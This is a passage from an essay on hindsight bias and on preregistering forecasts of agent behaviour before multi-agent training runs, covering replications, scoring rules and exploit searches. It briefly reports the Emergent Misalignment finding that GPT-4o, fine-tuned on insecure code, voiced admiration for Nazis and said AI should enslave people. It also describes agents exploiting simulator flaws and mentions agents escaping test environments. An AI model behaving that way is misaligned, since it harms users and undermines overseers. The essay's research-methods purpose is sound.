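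People can reasonably revise an estimate after seeing an outcome, but they are mistaken if they treat the new estimate as the one they held before. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. The judge should now think such a victory more likely next time. Someone who has watched a runner block the doorway in the tag game should likewise expect it in the next run.

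### Do research findings look obvious afterwards?

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, ran three experiments to test whether people think they knew scientific results all along. Participants read how a study worked, then either read its result or considered that result as a possibility. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), people who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. Asking them to explain how the study could have had the opposite result reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

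Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, a team led by Chen repeated the first of the three experiments in 2021 with 608 people and found the bias again. The average effect was d = 0.40, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 61% of the time a random person who knows the result will find it more predictable than a random person who doesn't.

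FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper, by the same team (890 participants, d = 0.60), and two failed ones, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and others (2025). Both failed studies also looked at symptoms of depression, and they may be the same study reported twice.

Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. All participants had to explain an alternative outcome before rating their surprise, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. They couldn't test this because they had no group that skipped the explanation.

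These experiments give good reason to distrust a designer's memory, but they don't provide a way to correct it, such as taking ten points off the probability the designer remembers. The participants were mostly judging brief descriptions of other people's wars, patients and studies. Designers who have worked on a simulator for a year might remember their expectations better, or they might have explained the result so often that they remember them worse. The appeal of a surprising story also pushes designers to understate how much they expected the result, and nobody has measured the size of that effect in these cases.

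### The case for asking first

In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) propose that researchers routinely collect predictions of their results. Scientists often judge a finding by how surprising it is, but have no systematic record of what people in the field believed beforehand. The three economists expect such records to make results easier to interpret, help researchers design experiments, and reduce the bias against publishing studies that find no effect.

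The last benefit is that researchers can test their result against the average expert prediction, as DellaVigna and colleagues suggest, as well as against the usual assumption of no effect. A finding of no effect can then be informative, if the experts expected a large effect.

The same comparison works for a learned behaviour. Suppose that runners in the tag game block the doorway with the box in 14 of 20 training runs. This result is striking if we assume that agents never use the box, but it is about what forecasters predicted if they expected blocking in 65% of runs. If they expected it in only 20%, the chance of 14 or more under that forecast would be about two in a million, and the researchers could fairly say that the forecasters had been wrong.

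The three economists also set up a website for this purpose, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how it worked in its test phase. Researchers posted a survey that took 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters, mostly professors and graduate students, predicted the study's results. Researchers could look at the predictions before running the study and choose to measure something forecasters disagreed about. But a team that changes its experiment after seeing the forecasts needs to collect new ones, because the old ones were about a different experiment.

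### Experts, non-experts and simple rules

One of the largest tests of such forecasts is *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). Online workers alternately pressed the A and B keys, as Vivalt explained in a talk, and different groups got different incentives to keep going. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 of these incentives would work, and compared their forecasts with those of students and members of the public.

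The experts' average forecast was quite accurate, and better than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. If one forecaster says a behaviour will appear in 30% of runs, another says 70%, and it appears in half, both are wrong by 20 points but their average is right.

Experts as a group were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the incentives. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience of the setting were no more accurate than other experts. DellaVigna and Pope also used non-experts' effort, confidence and earlier accuracy to identify some who went on to predict better than the experts. These findings surprised the forecasters.

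*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reanalyses five forecasting studies, comparing the scientists' predictions with those from simple statistical models and rules of thumb, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect. The scientists did no better than these, and often did worse, because they expected interventions to work better than they do.

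So forecasters must do more than beat other people to show foresight. For trained agents, a comparable rule of thumb would be that they will do whatever most directly earns reward. This rule predicts running and chasing in hide-and-seek, and standing up in the wrestling games, without any insight into either. A forecaster who did no better than the rule would have shown only that they knew what the agents were rewarded for.

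It is uncertain how far results about key-pressing carry over to machine learning. Economists can draw on decades of experiments on incentives, while a new simulated arena has no database of earlier studies. Even such a database is of limited help, since Vivalt found that using one to predict a study's effect could give an error larger than the effect itself.

### A maze, a survey and a trial with programmers

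AI researchers have occasionally collected predictions too. Three examples from 2023 and 2025 differ in what the forecasters had to do.

In March 2023 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner and his collaborators asked readers of the forum LessWrong to predict the team's findings about a neural network that moves a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. Readers knew this, and had to predict how the mouse would behave when the cheese could be anywhere and what the team would find inside the network. Some questions were open-ended, and others asked for the probability of a particular finding.

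The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close. Open questions are hard to score against a mixed result like this, because a reader who wrote "it will want the cheese" and one who wrote "it will head for the corner" could both claim to be partly right. Asking readers for the probability that the mouse would reach the cheese in more than half of the mazes would have left much less room for argument.

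Turner's team had already studied the network, so the answers show what outsiders could foresee, not what the team had expected. The outsiders were volunteers who followed this kind of research and may have known more about it than most machine-learning researchers.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained the language model GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including admiration for Nazi leaders and the opinion that AI should enslave people. Before releasing the paper, the team showed researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

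This is close to what Fischhoff did with the students who had read no outcome. The researchers didn't know which results were real, so hindsight couldn't make the real ones look obvious. Their ratings are therefore much better evidence of surprise than recollections would be. But the team chose the rest of the list, and a strange result seems stranger when the others are dull. A list also mentions outcomes that respondents might never have thought of. And "highly surprising" is not a probability, so we can't use it to calculate a loss in bits or compare it with a forecast for another experiment.

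The third example has the clearest numbers. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI tools. They asked the programmers beforehand how much the tools would change how long they took, and asked experts in economics and machine learning the same question.

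| Who estimated | Estimated change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the trial | 24% less |
| Economics experts | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

All the groups got the direction wrong. The programmers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points and the experts' forecasts by 57 or 58, so the programmers, who knew the work first-hand, did somewhat better. Averaging the forecasts would not have corrected them, because most of the errors were in the same direction.

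In their second estimate, made after doing the work but before seeing the measurements, the programmers still wrongly thought that the tools had saved them time. Hindsight bias can't explain this error, since it depends on knowing the outcome. Designers who watch a lot of training without counting anything could likewise be confident but mistaken about how often agents do something.

Such a result can date quickly. In February 2026 METR reported a follow-up with newer tools, in which programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with AI making no difference. METR also warned that they were unreliable, because some programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The 2025 forecasts may have fit 2026 better than 2025. They were still incorrect, because they were about the tools and tasks in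 the first trial.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers could use a language model to forecast the results of thousands of experiments for little money, and could repeat a forecast after changing one rule. The danger is that the model's training text already included the results. A model that "predicts" box surfing in 2026, for example, was almost certainly trained on descriptions of it.

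Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a system two competing research ideas, such as two methods for the same problem, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. To prevent leakage, they tested the system on 1,585 pairs of ideas from papers that appeared after the underlying model's training cut-off.

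The system combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on earlier pairs with a tool that looked up related papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, without the extra training, did no better than guessing. Both models are old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

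A cut-off date doesn't fully prevent leakage, because researchers often discuss a result in talks or drafts before the paper appears, and a search tool can find material that wasn't in the model's training data. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on unpublished ideas, where it scored 63.6%, better than chance but well below 77%. The gap doesn't measure leakage, because the unpublished ideas may have been harder.

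Choosing the better of two methods is also much easier than foreseeing a strategy, because the system only has to pick from the answers it is given. Someone forecasting the results of hide-and-seek would have had to think of riding on a box before giving it any probability.

### Has anyone forecast a multi-agent training run?

The papers on hide-and-seek, simulated wrestling, two-a-side football, Capture the Flag, OpenAI Five and Gathering report no forecasts collected from people before training. These are only six well-known projects, and a less famous study may have published such forecasts. Ruling that out would take a systematic search of papers, preregistered plans and prediction platforms.

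Among recent studies of groups of agents, the one by Liu, Shang and colleagues comes closest to testing how well people predict results. They recorded predictions before running their simulations with language-model agents. But the researchers made the predictions themselves, and predicted only whether a number would go up or down, not which strategies would appear. The agents' models also did not learn during the simulations.

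## How could predictions be collected before a multi-agent training run?

A team that wants forecasts of particular strategies before it trains its agents could collect them in eight steps:

1. Freeze and publish the environment, the reward, the training settings and the number of runs.
2. Choose several groups of forecasters and keep their answers separate.
3. Ask each forecaster to list the behaviours they expect, before showing them any options.
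4. Write a rule for deciding whether a run shows each listed behaviour.
5. Ask for the probability of each behaviour, the order in which they will appear, and the probability of something not listed.
6. Train the agents.
7. Have people who haven't seen the forecasts label the runs.
8. Publish the result of every run next to the forecasts.

Much of the procedure for collecting predictions comes from preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before gathering data. Preregistration has long been standard for clinical trials and is now common in psychology. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require it.

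### What happened when machine-learning researchers preregistered

Machine-learning researchers tried preregistration at workshops of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) invited papers without results. Reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments, which the authors ran after acceptance. The organisers wanted to save negative results from going unreported. Researchers often leave them out, and other groups then waste time finding them again.

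The published volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 papers with results. One of them, *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020), proposed that a network would cope better with new situations if its connections had to share a small number of learning rules. A simulated four-legged walker travelled an average distance of 928 when each connection had its own rule, but hardly moved when connections shared rules, averaging between −1 and 3. Palm and colleagues wrote that the results did not support their hypothesis and labelled their later attempts to make the method work as post hoc. But they gave the hypothesis no probability, so we can't tell how surprised they should have been.

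Not every plan led to published results. Seven of the eight proposals presented as talks in 2020 appear in the volume. Judging by the titles, the missing one, on antagonistic agents in games, seems to be the only one of the eight about agents that affect one another. The organisers accepted ten proposals the following year, according to the workshop's web page, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, but dblp's bibliography page, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists only three papers with results. The other seven teams may have run out of time or published elsewhere.

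NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* calls the 2020 pilot successful. The pilot showed that researchers can work this way and will publish a failed hypothesis, but a list of papers is not enough to tell whether their results were more reliable. The drop from ten plans to three papers should concern anyone who collects forecasts, because if teams could quietly abandon projects whose forecasts had come true, surprises would be overrepresented in the published ones.

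Registering a vague plan may achieve little. In an abstract for the Royal Society's *The promises and pitfalls of preregistration* (2024), the economist Abel Brodeur described a study of randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. The study found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking. "We expect emergent tool use" would also be too vague to be much use as a forecast, because almost any handling of a box could count as tool use.

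Researchers may also fill in a form without understanding its purpose. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, had six PhD students preregister a small prediction task, then asked what they would do if their model did worse than expected on the test data. Three described steps that would have reused the test data and made their final score too optimistic. A team would make a similar mistake if it saw no forts in its first runs, changed the arena and kept the old forecasts.

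### Freezing the game

Software can enforce a freeze on the protocol. For *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), researchers wrote a command that blocked every experiment unless the protocol file was identical to the version they had committed. They logged every departure from the protocol in a file that allowed additions but not deletions. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) includes a table of every preregistered analysis and every recorded deviation.

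For a multi-agent run, the frozen files should include the simulator, the reward, any shaping or curriculum, the learning algorithm, the mix of opponents and the length of training. The length is easy to overlook, but it affects which behaviours appear. If OpenAI had stopped hide-and-seek after 300 million episodes, the agents would not yet have learned box surfing.

The team should draw the random seeds after the freeze, for instance from a public lottery, so that it can't have already seen those runs. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, apply a similar idea to studies that rely on language models. Researchers commit to their prompts and analysis, then use the first suitable model released afterwards. In the paper's own preregistered test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on an earlier model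 did not produce one on the new model. The test was small, but Thomas and colleagues had already found similar rates, of about 73%, across a larger set of models and two tasks. The method would suit simulated societies of language-model agents, where a group pattern might depend on the particular model used.

New random seeds offer less protection than a new model, because designers may already know what pilot runs produced. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. A game's designers would list its earlier versions and, ideally, forecast twice, once before any agent has trained in any version and again when the final version is frozen.

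### Whom to ask, and what to ask first

Surprise depends on the observer, so the groups should not be merged into one panel.

| Forecasters | What their forecasts can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | What the laboratory expected | They may have seen earlier versions |
| Outside specialists | What people who understand training expected from the rules | They have less time to study the game |
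| Players | What people expected after controlling the agents by hand | They may assume that agents will play as people do |
| Language models | What a program with wide reading predicts from the rules | Their training text may describe the same game |

Players are worth including because designers tend to think of their rules as they meant them to work. Someone who had spent an afternoon playing a seeker might well have grabbed the box they were standing on out of curiosity.

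Language models cost little to query, so the team can ask for hundreds of predictions, changing one rule of the game each time. The team should use a new game and record the exact model and prompt, as Vaccaro's template requires for the model and prompt. It should also score the simple prediction that agents will do whatever most directly earns reward, as a baseline for all the forecasters.

Each forecaster first writes down the behaviours they expect, working alone and without a list of candidates, because a list would suggest behaviours they had not thought of. These answers also distinguish a forecaster who never thought of a behaviour such as box surfing from one who thought of it and dismissed it. On the available evidence, OpenAI's designers had not thought of box surfing.

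Someone outside the team then merges the lists, removes duplicates and records how many people named each behaviour. Forecasters give a probability for every item on the combined list, including "something not listed". The team should say in advance how often an unlisted behaviour has to occur before it counts.

Suppose a forecaster gives "something not listed" a probability of 0.6, and the agents learn a trick that was on nobody's list. The forecaster was right to expect something unlisted but gave no probability for this trick. That probability can't have been higher than 0.6, because the trick is only one of the unlisted behaviours that could have appeared.

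Forecasts of when each strategy will appear, in episodes, would test more than forecasts of the order. Most of the strategies in hide-and-seek respond to an earlier one, so anyone who had thought of all six could have worked out most of the order. Getting the order right is therefore less impressive than it would be if all 720 possible orders were equally likely.

### Deciding what counts

Forecasters need a definition of "fort" before they estimate the probability that forts will appear. For example, a run might count as showing forts if, in at least half of 100 test games at the end of training, walls and locked boxes completely enclose the hiders when the preparation phase ends. A program could check this from the recorded positions.

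The choice of rule can greatly change the apparent result. Hofman and colleagues give an example from research on how widely social media posts are shared. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result and call the model a success.

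Rules should also cover awkward cases. The preregistered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out when they answer medical questions, excluded empty answers, but the researchers later scored those from GPT-5.2. They disclosed the change and noted that under the original rules, their first hypothesis held for five of six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). In a game, awkward cases would include runs that crash and forts that fall apart halfway through an episode.

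A program can't recognise a strategy that nobody has defined, so people still have to watch recordings. These coders should not have seen the forecasts. If they knew that specialists had given a trick a 3% chance, they might be too eager to find it or too quick to dismiss it. Two coders should label each run independently, and the team should report how often they agreed. The coders should also describe any repeated behaviour that fits none of the rules, and a third person can then check whether it was on a forecaster's list.

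### Scoring the forecasts

Surprisal is the standard name for the loss used earlier, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An outcome with one bit of surprisal is as likely as a fair coin landing heads, and each extra bit halves the probability. The hide-and-seek forecasts in this table are invented.

| Behaviour | Invented forecast | Surprisal when it appears |
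|---|---|---|
| Forts | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |
| Ramp use | 0.60 | 0.74 bits |
| Ramp defence | 0.40 | 1.32 bits |
| Box surfing | 0.03 | 5.06 bits |

With these forecasts, box surfing would be about as surprising as five heads in a row, while forts would hardly be surprising. If a behaviour doesn't appear, the surprisal is −log₂(1 − p). Someone who was 90% sure of a large fort in the food-protection game would have had a surprisal of 3.32 bits when the hiders trapped the seekers instead.

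A forecaster who knows how the scoring works shouldn't be able to do better by giving a number they don't believe. A proper scoring rule is one under which honest forecasts give the best expected score. Surprisal is proper, and so is the Brier score, which is easier to check by hand. If o is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is (p − o)², and lower is better. For a forecaster who believes that the true probability is q, the expected score is

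q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p = q, so honesty is best.

Scoring by the absolute difference between p and o isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. A forecaster who believes a behaviour has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying zero. Forecasters would therefore get the best expected score by saying zero for every behaviour they thought unlikely.

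A proper scoring rule is only guaranteed to reward honest forecasts if forecasters want the best expected score and can't influence the outcome. If there is a prize for the single best forecaster, an extreme forecast may be the best way to win, even if it worsens the expected score. Designers could influence the outcome by changing the environment, which is another reason to freeze it before they forecast. Surprisal becomes infinite if someone gives a probability of zero to a behaviour that appears, so the form could limit answers to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

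The team can average the surprisal across several runs. If runners in the tag game block the doorway in 14 of 20 runs, a forecaster who said 65% averages 0.89 bits per run, and one who said 20% averages 1.72. But these results only show how well each forecaster understands one game. The team would need many different games to test whether specialists are generally good at predicting what agents will do.

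### Why one surprise proves little

Suppose the combined list contains 40 unlikely behaviours and the forecasters give each a 3% chance. If they are right, and the behaviours are independent, the chance that at least one appears is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ = 0.70

If forecasters gave each of 40 independent behaviours a 3% chance of appearing (a surprisal of 5.06 bits), an average of 1.2 would appear even if every forecast was perfect, so a team could expect to see one. The chance of four or more appearing is only about 3%, so that result would suggest that the forecasters had underestimated what the agents could do. Readers can make this comparison only if the team also publishes the behaviours that never appeared.

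The behaviours are probably not independent in a game where one strategy leads to another. In the extreme case, all 40 depend on the same flaw in the simulator and appear together or not at all. The chance of seeing at least one is then 3% instead of 70%, and seeing all 40 would count as only one surprise. The team could ask forecasters for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of surf defence if box surfing appears.

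### Strategies that no run has shown yet

After the runs, a team may want to know how likely the next one is to produce something new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains, their estimate uses the items seen exactly once:

chance of something new ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

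To apply it here, give each run one label for its main strategy. Suppose that in 20 runs of the tag game, the runner blocks the doorway in 14, just flees in four, and in each of the other two does something seen in no other run. The estimated chance that the next run will produce a new strategy is 2/20, or 10%.

The estimate assumes the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Runs with separate seeds in a frozen environment meet this condition, but 20 checkpoints from one training run don't. The estimate is also rough when there are few runs. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case, the average squared error is a little over 0.6/n, where n is the number of observations. For 20 runs, that is an error of about 17 percentage points.

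The estimate also doesn't apply to longer training. If OpenAI had stopped its three main runs just after ramp defence, every stage would have appeared in all three. No stage would have appeared in only one run, so the estimated chance of something new would have been zero. That might have been accurate for a fourth run of the same length, but box surfing appeared when training continued.

### Answering the objections

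Nobody can list everything agents might do, so forecasters assign the remaining probability to "something not listed". An unlisted behaviour therefore has no exact surprisal. The team can report only that nobody named it and how much probability forecasters gave to "something not listed".

A harder problem is that anyone can make a behaviour look less likely by describing it in more detail. Suppose forecasters give forts a probability of 0.9, think a fifth of forts will use exactly three boxes, and expect a quarter of those to be in the north-east corner. A three-box fort in the north-east corner then has a probability of 0.045 and a surprisal of 4.47 bits. That is nearly as high as the surprisal of box surfing, even though such a fort would not be an impressive result.

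Fixing the descriptions before training prevents the team from adding details afterwards. It also helps to ask about broad and narrow versions of the same behaviour. Suppose forecasters had given a 0.3 chance that seekers would somehow get past locked ramps and, if they did, a 0.1 chance that they would do it by riding a box. Together these give the 0.03 from the table, and the surprisals add up:

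1.74 + 3.32 = 5.06 bits

So about a third of the surprise would have come from the seekers finding any way in, and the rest from the method they used. For the three-box fort, nearly all of the surprise comes from the number of boxes and the corner, which don't matter to the game.

Forecasts could also change the experiment. If a player predicts box surfing, the designers may remove the flaw or, if they want a good video, extend training until it appears. An outsider can prevent this by keeping the forecasts sealed until the runs are complete, and can publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. If a forecast describes something dangerous, such as agents breaking out of a test environment, the outsider should tell the designers at once. If they then change the system, they need to freeze the new version and collect new forecasts.

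Experts will disagree, sometimes widely. Suppose four of five specialists give box surfing a 1% chance and the fifth gives it 41%. If it appears, the surprisal is 3.47 bits under their average forecast of 9%, but 6.64 bits for each of the four and 1.29 bits for the fifth. Reporting only the average would hide that one specialist thought the behaviour fairly likely. With enough forecasters, someone will nearly always guess right, so the team should also check whether the fifth specialist gave the correct reason and did well on other behaviours.

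A dishonest team could train its agents in secret, then "predict" the behaviour it had already seen or pretend not to have expected it. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can always lie but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. Forecasts from outsiders help more, because the team doesn't write them. The team could still make the result look surprising by recruiting forecasters who know little about training, so it should publish its criteria for choosing them along with the environment.

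A paper in which every forecast came true might also be hard to publish. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue for registered reports, which a journal reviews before the study has any results. This format would suit forecasting studies well, because a journal that has accepted the plan can't then reject the paper for being unsurprising.

### Looking for exploits before training

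A team can also find out what the environment allows before training, without using forecasters. It can give a few people a fixed amount of time, say 40 hours, to look for exploits in the game, and run a search program that tries large numbers of action sequences. Neither method requires predicting whether an agent would ever learn the behaviours it finds.

To look for tricks like box surfing, the program could place an agent in every unusual position the agent can reach, such as on a ramp, on a box or wedged into a corner, and try short sequences of actions from there. With five basic actions, there are only 125 sequences of three. To detect odd results, the program could raise an alarm whenever an object leaves the arena, or whenever an agent that isn't touching the floor picks up speed sideways. The second alarm would have caught box surfing without anyone having thought of it. It would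 also go off when an agent walked up a ramp, so people would have to sort through the alarms.

Rewarding the program only for reaching new states might not be enough, because OpenAI's novelty-seeking agents seemed aimless. *STADS* (2018) offers a way to decide when to stop searching. It treats automated software testing as the discovery of species and uses Good and Turing's method to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new species. The method works best when all tests are generated at random in the same way, since a program that concentrates on promising areas no longer makes independent draws.

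If such a search had found box surfing in an afternoon, the designers could still have said they hadn't expected it, but they couldn't have claimed that finding it required training agents for hundreds of millions of episodes. A long search that missed the trick would have strengthened the case that it was hard to foresee. But finding a trick doesn't show that agents will learn it, because many tricks earn no reward or take too long to discover.

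Forecasters could therefore answer twice, before and after seeing what the search found. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they raise the probability of box surfing from 0.03 to 0.4 once they know the simulator allows it. The surprisal falls from 5.06 bits to 1.32, so 3.74 bits came from not knowing the environment and the remaining 1.32 from not knowing what the agents would learn.
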